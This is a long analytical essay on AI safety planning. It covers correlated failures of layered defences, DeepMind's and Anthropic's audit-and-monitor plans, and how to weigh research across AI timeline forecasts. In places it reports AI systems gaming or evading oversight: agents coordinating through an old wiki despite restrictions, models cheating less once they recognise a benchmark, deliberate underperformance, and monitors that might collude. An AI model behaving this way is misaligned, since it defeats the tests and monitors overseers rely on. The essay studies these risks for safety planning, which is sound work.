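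Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it is based on argument rather than measured failures. It counts a condition as a cause of failure if a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it, so two techniques could share a cause and still seldom fail in the same case. The analysis suggests which techniques belong together, but it can't supply a value for *c*. It also leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, which may be the layers least like the training methods.

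*c* may not stay fixed either. *Unsafe at any AUC* objects that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a paper on defences against misuse, notes that attackers can look for weaknesses the defences share. A misaligned model could do the same. The chance of a shared failure would then grow as models become more capable, even if the safeguards did not change.

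### Google DeepMind's plan as a chain

Shah and colleagues describe a plan with two layers of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, using AI systems to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. The second is to assume that training has failed, and to restrict the model's access and monitor it as one would an untrusted insider.

Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, considers this the best plan from any leading AI company, as far as he knows. But he thinks it depends on at least eight conditions, and the failure of any one could break the whole plan. For example, capabilities must improve without unexpectedly large jumps, and there must be enough time to respond to new capabilities. Someone must also know which capability level is dangerous, and tests must reveal dangerous capabilities where they exist.

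The other four, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, concern the use of AI to do alignment research:

- People can align that AI, or spot its misalignment easily, or use it safely without aligning it.
- Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment research.
- An AI useful enough to solve alignment is not itself an existential threat.
- An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment at all.

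If each of the eight conditions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all eight hold would be 43%. They are probably not independent, since gradual progress, for example, also tends to leave more time to respond. This kind of correlation raises the chance that all eight hold, up to 90% if they always held or failed together. When one working layer of protection is enough, correlation between the layers instead lowers the chance of success, because they are more likely to fail together.

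Dickens concedes that the condition about aligning the research AI can be met in any of three ways, and that the two lines of defence give the plan some breadth. He wants much more breadth, with separate actions that depend on different conditions. If three actions each depend on a separate condition with a 70% chance of holding, there is a 97% chance that at least one works, while a plan that needs all three conditions has only a 34% chance of having them all hold.

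His reading also gives automated research a bigger role than the plan does. Shah and colleagues want to automate alignment research where feasible, but it isn't their primary aim. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, one of their co-authors, told Filan that the plan is a somewhat diversified portfolio that would concentrate on AI researchers if progress accelerated sharply. The last four conditions are therefore essential if progress is fast but less so if it is slow.

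Albanie also said that development would have to stop if the company couldn't make a strong enough case that continuing was safe. A broken condition would then delay development instead of causing a catastrophe, but only if the company noticed the problem and stopped, and no competitor went ahead.

The criticism is strongest where both lines of defence depend on the same assumption. The plan explicitly assumes that capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research that go into them. A large enough jump could defeat the training methods and the monitoring at once. In the discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan*, one commenter defends the approach, saying it should handle larger jumps than those between past GPT models. Another finds the assumption reasonable but not certain enough to support a safety case.

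AI monitors could be another shared weakness, because a misaligned monitor might choose not to report a misaligned model, a danger Shah and colleagues acknowledge. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation used an old wiki site to communicate with each other despite restrictions. This is evidence that agents can coordinate against the rules, but it doesn't show that a monitor would join them.

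The plan is better described as two layers that share a few conditions than as a chain of eight links. If those shared conditions have an 80% chance of holding, and neither layer works without them, every technique in the plan removes 20% less risk than it would if they were certain to hold. Faster work on monitoring can't reduce this loss, but faster work on tests for dangerous capabilities might, because it makes one of the conditions more likely to hold.

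### Anthropic's bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* expects that nobody will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a training method will work. It proposes that developers instead train a model with existing methods and audit it in many ways at once. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again, and they would keep monitoring the model once it was in use. The essay calls these checks bumpers, after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. It suggests about half a dozen largely independent ones and doesn't expect any of them to be reliable alone.

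Detection has a best-shot structure here because one alarm is enough. If each of six bumpers independently catches half of all misaligned models, only 1.6% get past all six.

That doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 1.6% chance of being misaligned, because the developer keeps trying until some model passes. Let *a* be the chance that one attempt at training produces an aligned model, and *m* the chance that a misaligned model passes every bumper. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the final model is misaligned is

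$$\frac{(1-a)\,m}{a+(1-a)\,m}$$

The table compares six independent bumpers with six that share a blind spot, which lets 10% of misaligned models get past all of them. In both cases, each bumper catches half of misaligned models.

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Final model misaligned, independent bumpers | Final model misaligned, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 10% |
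| 10% | 12% | 49% |
| 1% | 61% | 91% |

The essay acknowledges this selection effect and notes that its size depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with. It suggests that with excellent versions of all the bumpers, developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. That is a demanding standard, because if only one attempt in a thousand produced an aligned model, each of six independent bumpers would have to catch about 78% of misaligned models to keep the final risk to 10%. The risk would be higher if retraining taught models to hide the warning signs.

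One possible blind spot is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

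peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured a change in one test environment. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post calls these results very tentative, and they came from a couple of days' work.

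*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a different pattern, in which six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. Tests that make models look worse than they are would cause needless retraining, which is less dangerous than missing a misaligned model. But a model's guess about the purpose of a test could distort several bumpers at once.

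People can also share a blind spot. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), standard alignment tests don't measure most of the behaviours involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Someone has to imagine a dangerous behaviour before writing a test for it, so six tests based on the same list of worries may all miss the same behaviour.

Bumpers that examine a model's internal workings or monitor it in real use are less likely to share these weaknesses. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with hidden behaviours, cites an earlier study in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

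One bumper is enough for detection, but developers must also be able to find the cause and train a better model, and competition must leave them time to do so. The bumpers are therefore best-shot, within a plan that is weakest-link because it needs all of these conditions to hold. According to the essay, its main assumptions will probably start to fail once models are substantially better than people at reasoning.

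Training may well be the weakest part. If each training attempt has a 10% chance of success and the bumpers share a blind spot, adding a seventh bumper of the same kind lowers the final risk only from 49% to 48%. Using a training method that succeeds half the time lowers it from 49% to 10%.

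## Whether a month is worth more if advanced AI comes soon

Ord's point about nearsightedness, which earlier counted against doing research too early, also suggests that a month of safety work today is likely to be better aimed if advanced AI comes soon. Ord argues that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. If advanced AI arrives in 2029, this month's work will probably have to apply to systems much like today's, built by companies that are already well known, whereas if it arrives in 2045, the work may have to apply to a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet.

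Better aim is one reason a month might have more *leverage*, meaning it reduces risk more, if advanced AI comes soon. There are several other considerations, and some suggest it would have less.

### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt compared the value of an extra unit of work on two versions of the safety problem. In the "soon" version, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, or by 2035. In the "later" version, it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. The value of the extra unit is the probability *p* of facing that version, multiplied by the chance that the unit solves it.

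For that chance, Cotton-Barratt uses the logarithmic curve, so the chance is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is all the work done on a problem by the time the world needs the solution. He multiplies it by a factor *n* for how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is how nearsightedness enters the model. The comparison is then

$$\frac{v_{\text{soon}}}{v_{\text{later}}} = \frac{p_{\text{soon}}}{p_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{n_{\text{soon}}}{n_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{soon}}}$$

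Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio. Their median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case as to the later one, and that the later case would get 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was much less likely.

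This model assumes that today's work doesn't affect how much other people do. In his second model, where early work keeps its full proportional effect, an extra unit is worth more on whichever problem has had less work so far. The median estimate was that the later problem had received 3 times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable as on the earlier one.

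The two answers are closer than they look, because both include the probability of each arrival date for advanced AI. Without that probability, work on the problem of AI arriving soon has 15 times the leverage in the first model and 3 times in the second. The second model ranks the later problem higher only because early AI has a low probability.

Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither problem was ahead by several orders of magnitude. He leaned weakly towards more work on early AI, partly because people may avoid it for fear of looking silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance, the work will very probably look wasted afterwards, even if it was a good bet. He also worried that if people take such work as a prediction that AI is coming soon, and it doesn't come, it may be harder to draw attention to the later scenarios, which are more likely.

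### How easily the answer flips

The median for the likelihood comes from only eight people, whose estimates after a discussion ranged from 0.17 to 1.7. The median for each of the other ratios comes from only five estimates, made without discussion. The table changes one ratio at a time and keeps the others at their medians. A result above 1 favours the soon problem.

| Estimate | Total work, later ÷ soon | First model | Past work, later ÷ soon | Second model |
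|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.4 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Second | 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Median | 10 | 3.3 | 3 | 0.66 |
| Fourth | 20 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Highest | 30 | 9.9 | 10 | 2.2 |

One of the five estimates of total work reverses the first model's answer, and two of the five estimates of past work reverse the second model's answer. Relevance estimates ran from 0.5 to 3. In the first model, the lowest estimates of every ratio favour the later problem by a factor of about 8, and the highest favour the earlier problem by a factor of about 150. Perhaps nobody held either combination of views, but Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might turn a definite preference for one problem into a definite preference for the other.

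The choice of curve also matters. If success follows the square root of total work, as it may in young fields, ten times as much work makes an extra unit only about 3.2 times less valuable. The first model's answer then drops from 3.3 to 1.04, so a month is worth almost the same whether advanced AI comes soon or later.

Nobody knows how large the field will be if AI comes late. An extra unit of work is worth 1/*r*, so its expected value depends on the average of 1/*r*, not the average of *r*. Cotton-Barratt mentions this in passing, and an answer to the forum question *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* shows how much it can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world takes AI risk seriously and the field grows ten-thousandfold, and a 50% chance that it stays about the size it is now. Work aimed at late AI then loses only about half its value, because it keeps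 all of its value if the field stays small. Using the average field size, about 5,000 times today's, would make the same work seem almost worthless.

The same correction could reverse the 2015 result. If the later problem is equally likely to get the same amount of work as the earlier one or 19 times as much, the average ratio is still 10. But the average of 1/*r* is 0.53, so the factor of 10 in the formula shrinks to 1.9 and the answer falls from 3.3 to 0.63. Long timelines give the field time to grow, but people may also lose interest in that time. One contributor to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* expects AI safety to be neglected on very long timelines too, because a slump in AI would have made the people who warned about AI look foolish.

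According to the answer about field size, the comparison also depends on when useful work can happen. If AI is 60 years away, even a field that stays small will have done 60 years of work by then, compared with perhaps 15 if AI comes sooner. But if only work done in the last ten years before AI is useful, the field may be no better prepared in the late case than in the early one. A month of work today would then do little for the late case, even though that case is just as neglected.

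### What Forethought found in 2026

By 2026, "soon" meant a much nearer date. In a January note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept two common arguments for concentrating on the earliest date. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and the risk of AI takeover is higher, so the same effort can reduce it by more.

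On the other hand, if advanced AI comes later, people have more time to build up money, skills and knowledge. The note cites growth of 10 to 25% a year in the effective altruism community and suggests that a similar pace is possible for another decade or two. Researchers would also have longer to discover which problems matter. Some threats that now look important, such as AI-assisted coups, have had thorough public analysis only in the last few years. But governments and other funders would also have longer to recognise the risks, so there might be fewer good opportunities left.

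The note's main addition is an estimate of how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, because preventing one is worth more if that future is better. For each date, each author estimated four probabilities, each conditional on avoiding takeover and on the outcomes in the rows above it. The product of the four is the value of the future on a scale where 1 is close to the best achievable.

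| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure to reflect or to reach good compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
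| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both put the highest value on the 2035 timeline, with Taylor's figure 29% higher than for 2027 and MacAskill's 54% higher. A rapid, early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If the United States dominates, Taylor puts the risk of a coup there at about 22% on the 2027 timeline and 10% on the 2035 one. But by 2045, they think China is much more likely to lead, and they expect that to concentrate power more.

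On these estimates, someone should aim at 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% or 54% more in that case than in the 2035 case. Someone who could remove 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to remove about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The paper considers it plausible that experienced researchers and policy people who can start at once would meet this threshold, but doubtful that funders would, since large sums are hard to use well at short notice. It therefore recommends that direct workers focus on the earlier dates and funders on dates nearer 2035. For work on improving a future without takeover, it tentatively favours dates more than ten years away, when people are more likely to have survived to enjoy the improvement.

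Taylor and MacAskill describe the note as rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Before working through the numbers, they expected the value of the future to keep rising with later dates. They write that they could easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values and reflection, which are also the hardest to check. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the stated 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.

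The table doesn't matter to anyone who counts only the probability of catastrophe. For them, the comparison depends on how much takeover risk the same effort removes at each date, which the note doesn't estimate. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) does estimate this. Compared with AI coming between 2029 and 2036, it gives work three times the leverage if AI comes before 2029 and a third of the leverage if AI comes after 2036, a ninefold difference between the earliest and latest periods. tlevin adapted these multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and says they may well be totally wrong.

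### Whether riskier futures offer more leverage

The arguments behind those multipliers come largely from Greenblatt's reply to Ord (2026). *Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay, recommends planning for a wide range of dates for AI's arrival and suggests that slow-building projects often have more leverage if AI comes late. Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought that most people, or at least most of the skilled labour available, should focus on short timelines.

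Besides citing neglect, he argues that people can target their work better if advanced AI comes soon, because less of the world will have changed by then. Ord makes the same point about nearsightedness. He also expects people to think more clearly about a concrete, nearby situation than about a remote one. Finally, he thinks short timelines are riskier and that riskier futures offer more leverage for most kinds of work, though he says this depends on his views about the size of the risk.

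It depends on them a great deal. Suppose a piece of work reduces the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, whatever they were before. The reduction in percentage points is then largest when the risk is near 50%:

| Risk of catastrophe without the work | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.7 |
| 45% | 2.6 |
| 75% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

If the risk is about 45% on short timelines and 7% on long ones, as with Greenblatt's Plans D and A, the same work does about four times as much good on a short timeline. Someone who instead thinks the risk is 99% on short timelines and 75% on long ones should expect the work to do nearly twenty times as much good on a long timeline.

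In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney describes how the choice between focusing on shorter or longer timelines depends on how likely catastrophe is. If it is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually short timelines, so effort should go to those. If it is very likely, the futures in which people survive are mostly ones with longer timelines, so effort should go to those instead. Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on shorter timelines are a bit stronger on balance. But two people who agree on timelines and on every fact about the field could still disagree about where a month of faster research does the most good, because one is more pessimistic.

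### Work that stays useful if AI comes later

Greenblatt also expects most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful, and to do little harm, if AI takes longer. He thinks work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well if AI comes soon.

Interpretability, scalable oversight and rules for the leading AI companies could all help in 2028, and most of what people learn from them should still be useful in 2038. But teaching school students about AI safety, or entering local politics in the hope of national office, achieves very little by 2028. Forethought's note adds that research aimed at short timelines builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI is slow to arrive.

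How well a technique transfers depends on which assumptions about AI it relies on. Monitoring a model's chain of thought is an obvious project for the next two years, but it may stop working on more capable models. A new approach to building AI could make much of today's work on language models obsolete. Research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors relies on fewer such assumptions. Transfer is therefore a good reason to prefer some short-timeline projects over others, but a weaker reason to prefer short-timeline projects in general.

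The claim that this work does little harm on longer timelines is more doubtful. One reader replied that Anthropic and other companies justify building more advanced AI partly by saying that it is coming soon anyway, so careful developers should be at the front. If that belief leads them to speed up AI, researchers lose the extra years that some techniques needed. Another reader thought such justifications didn't really influence what the companies do. The objection is also weak against projects that build a monitor or test an existing model without making AI more capable.

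Even if advanced AI may come too soon for long-timeline work to matter, transfer doesn't settle whether to put off the long-timeline work that has to start early. Forethought's note points out that some of this work suffers more the longer it is put off. For example, building up AI safety research in China will probably take a long time.

### When a month gains nothing

Neglect makes an extra month of research more valuable only if that month can still make a difference. An extra month always helps on the logarithmic curve, but for a technique that needs several more years of research, it can be worth least when the deadline is soonest.

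The table compares three cases for a deadline on a known date. The first technique should be ready in about 1 year, with a spread of six months, and the second in about 5 years, with a spread of eighteen months. The last column uses the logarithmic curve, with *k* at 0.13 as before, for a field that has already done five years of work at its present pace and keeps that pace. The table shows the gains from a one-month speed-up in percentage points, and the numbers are illustrative.

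| Deadline | Technique about 1 year away | Technique about 5 years away | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 6.6 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| In 3 years | 0.002 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| In 5 years | 0 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| In 8 years | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| In 12 years | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Only the logarithmic curve shows the steady decline that people assume when they say short timelines have more leverage. A month of work on the second technique is worth about 35 times as much if the deadline is five years away rather than one. If AI came early, that technique would be badly neglected, but an extra month of work wouldn't be enough to make it succeed.

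In Forethought's earliest scenario, AI systems fully automate AI research at the end of 2027. A training method with the seven-month adoption lag in the earlier example would have to be finished by the end of May 2027, which leaves less than six months for research as of December 2026. The note suggests that detailed plans for using existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines.

People also differ in how much they can finish before advanced AI arrives. A researcher inside a leading AI company might get a new monitor into use within weeks, while a student may need years before anyone uses their work. One contributor to *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* expected to have little influence if AI came very soon, and so focused on arrival dates at least four years away. That choice is sensible for someone in that position, even if the average month of safety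 work matters more when AI comes soon.

Unfinished research may still have some value, since AI systems could continue it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that this is a reason to start long-horizon research even for someone who thinks long timelines are unlikely. If AI systems did part of the remaining work, the five-year technique in the table would be less than five years away. But they would have to do that work before the deadline, and if the deadline is the moment when they take over the research, they may have almost no time to do it.

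## Acting when the date of the deadline is unknown

A month of faster research has a different value for each possible deadline. Someone who doesn't know the deadline can work out the value for each date, multiply it by the probability of that date, and add up the results:

$$\text{expected gain} \approx d\sum_i p_i\, r_i\, f_i(D_i)$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the deadline is *D*<sub>i</sub>, *f*<sub>i</sub>(*D*<sub>i</sub>) is the probability density of the technique becoming ready at *D*<sub>i</sub>, and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the risk the technique would remove. *r* and *f* can differ between futures, for example because leverage is higher in some or AI systems help more with the research. This is the shortfall formula with uncertainty about the deadline made explicit.

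Suppose the deadline is 2, 5 or 10 years away. A monitor for untrusted models is due in about 2.5 years and a new training method in about 5, each with a spread of 1 year. With *r* at 1, a one-month speed-up gains the following, in percentage points:

| Deadline | Probability | Month on the monitor | Month on the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 20% | 2.93 | 0.04 |
| In 5 years | 50% | 0.15 | 3.32 |
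| In 10 years | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.66 | 1.67 |

The two-year deadline is the least likely, but 89% of the monitor's value comes from it. A planner who used only the median deadline, five years away, would value a month on the monitor at 0.15 points, less than a quarter of the correct figure. Using only the mean, 5.9 years, would give 0.01 points. For the training method, using only the median would give 3.32 points, twice the correct figure, because this leaves out the 50% chance that the deadline falls when the month hardly matters.

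A single date, the mean, can replace the whole distribution of possible deadlines only if the value of a month gained is linear in the deadline date. Here that value rises to a peak and then falls, so no standard summary of the distribution, such as the mean or median, is safe to use.

### What the current forecasts predict

Forecasts of advanced AI are hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), they are about different events.

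*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts for two milestones. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Ord forecasts *transformative AI*, defined as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

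Two other forecasts combine many people's answers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the average answer on Metaculus, a forecasting site whose four-part definition of AGI includes robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, the latter being people with excellent records of forecasting political and economic events. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in every desk occupation, at no more than five times their cost.

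| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
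| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% range 3 to 100 years |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, at limited cost | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, at limited cost | 50% by 2047 |

The survey's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. Paul Christiano did not give a date, but according to Mowshowitz, he thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace.

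For alignment, the superhuman AI researcher is the closest match to the working deadline of fully automated research. The expert panel's event could come years later, because it requires a product on sale at a reasonable price and agreement among more than half the panel that AGI exists. The Metaculus definition is too strict because it requires robotics, but 80,000 Hours also calls it too lax, since an AI could meet it without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights. Longterm Wiki's copy of the Metaculus page shows an estimate of September 2032 on 15 March 2026. That estimate predates METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic, which prompted many of the November revisions.

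These differences greatly change how much a month of speed-up is worth. If a technique is sure to become ready during a certain period, finishing it a month sooner raises the chance that it is ready before the deadline by the probability that the deadline falls in a given month of that period. Spreading the 35–65% evenly over the fourteen months to the end of 2027 gives 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points per month. Ord's range implies a 10% chance in the first three years, or about 0.3 points per month. The expert panel's figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, or 0.12 points per month.

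The AI Futures Project assumes in all its figures that nobody deliberately slows AI down. It said explicitly in August 2026 that its forecasts are for progress as fast as is technically feasible. A planner who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027 should lower a 50% forecast for that year to 35%.

The forecasts also change quickly. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its software engineers if forced to choose. In 2025, Eli Lifland had moved his median for top-expert-dominating AI the other way, from 2031 to 2035. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave top-expert-dominating AI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, according to a reader's comment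 on the AI Futures Project blog.

By November, the whole group was at 35% or more. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and one version of their full model gives February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mowshowitz thinks they revised their forecasts in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

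Recent experience still favours the earlier forecasts over the expert panel's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. The panel's own short-term forecast has the same problem. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR reported 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. But underestimating one year's progress on software tasks doesn't prove that the experts are wrong about every desk job by 2050, so the later dates still deserve some weight.

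### Ord's broad timelines

Ord argues that people should respond to this disagreement with a broad distribution. Anyone confident in a narrow range must assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Many forecasters known for short timelines have broad distributions themselves. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo considered 2028 the most likely year for top-expert-dominating AI, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

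Ord divided that forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for all later terms. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability. The November revision moves much of that probability earlier, but even a 65% chance before 2028 leaves 35% for later.

Ord's example of a long project is a book, which takes about five years to plan, find a publisher for, write and have influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book has a 1 in 5 chance of being too late and keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. He once thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

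The 80% figure depends on the forecast. In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research about a 50% chance within five years. If full automation were the book's deadline, the book would keep only about half its value, and less on Lifland and colleagues' forecasts. A project that keeps only half its value can still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines.

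A long project can be worth starting even if hurrying it would add little value. Under Ord's distribution for the date of the deadline, the book keeps 80% of its value, and finishing it a month sooner preserves only about another third of a percentage point.

Governments could misuse a broad forecast in two ways. A minister might pick whichever credible date is most convenient, which Ord compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because the experts also think it may not. Or officials might wait for the uncertainty to go away, but it will probably last until there is time only for crude responses. For the volcano, Ord would want an evacuation plan in case it erupts soon, and earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to build them.

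He recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against AI arriving early. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and may even be betting on it, although he admits the whole portfolio of work is hard to know.

Dickens agreed about broad timelines but replied that this community is not hedging well. He thinks it does too much alignment research and too little to delay advanced AI, even though alignment is less likely to succeed if AI comes soon. He also sees many people researching other problems on the assumption that timelines are long, and almost never discussing in their reports how those problems would get solved if timelines were short. The best answer he knows for short timelines is to pause AI.

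Ord and Dickens partly measure different things. Ord looks at how much work people aim at early AI, while Dickens asks whether that work would succeed. Dickens's test is better for judging a hedge. In the example, however many teams work on the training method because they fear a two-year deadline, saving a month on it would gain only 0.04 points if that deadline came true.

But whether a pause is a good hedge depends on the technique. Postponing the two-year deadline by a year raises the monitor's chance of being ready from 31% to 69%, but the training method's only from 0.1% to 2%. People who expect to need the training method would have to secure a much longer pause, and the difficulty of doing so matters as much as the benefit.

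### What to keep flexible and what can wait

Suppose a team can save a month on either the monitor or the training method, but not both. If the team must choose now, the training method is better, gaining 1.67 points on average compared with 0.66 for the monitor. If the team could learn the deadline first, it would choose the monitor for a two-year deadline and the training method for a five-year one, gaining 2.25 points on average. Waiting to learn the deadline is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that gain by less than 26%.

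Money, computing power and general research skills are valuable partly because people can move them between projects in this way. Someone who has spent three years on a specialised method is much less free to switch. Cook and Corlouer's fire-alarm result, despite the error in its units, also suggested that warning is valuable to funders who still have money to spend.

A warning sign is useful in this way only if it changes what people do. If the relative odds of the five-year and ten-year deadlines stay the same, the monitor becomes the better choice once the chance of a two-year deadline passes 41%. A report that raises that chance from 20% to 35% should not change the team's decision, however alarming it is, but a report that raises it to 50% should. Teams can work out such switching points in advance so they don't have to rethink their plans after every new forecast.

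The same test shows which disagreements between forecasters matter. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, although Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Lifland replied that medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions. He also thought a one-year gap matters more when the dates are close than when they are a decade away, and he still found the lack of agreement somewhat concerning.

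One forecaster at the AI Futures Project expects uncertainty about AI timelines to shrink on average as evidence comes in, but says it could grow if AI seems further away, because the remaining probability would then cover more years. A funder who holds back money until forecasts agree could therefore wait a long time in the very futures where slow projects would have been worthwhile.

Whether a project can wait depends on how much time it has to spare, and long projects often have the least. Averaged over the three dates, starting a year late would lower the training method's chance of meeting the deadline by 17 percentage points and the monitor's by 8. But a one-year study that matters only if the deadline is at least five years away could start three years from now and still have a year to spare.

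Detailed plans for a distant date can often wait too. Ord notes that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a different core technology, a stronger Chinese chip industry and much stronger public feeling about AI. A plan built around today's companies and politicians would probably need replacing by then. Building a research field or a career in government can't be put off in the same way, because it takes years.

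### Specialists in a diversified field

If the chance of success at each deadline depends on the logarithm of the work aimed at it, a field should divide its effort in proportion to each date's probability multiplied by its leverage. With equal leverage, the field in the example should aim 20% of its work at the two-year deadline, 50% at the five-year one and 30% at the ten-year one. With tlevin's multipliers of 3, 1 and one-third, the shares become 50%, 42% and 8%. Half the field would then be hedging against the least likely date, instead of a fifth, but the multipliers are very uncertain.

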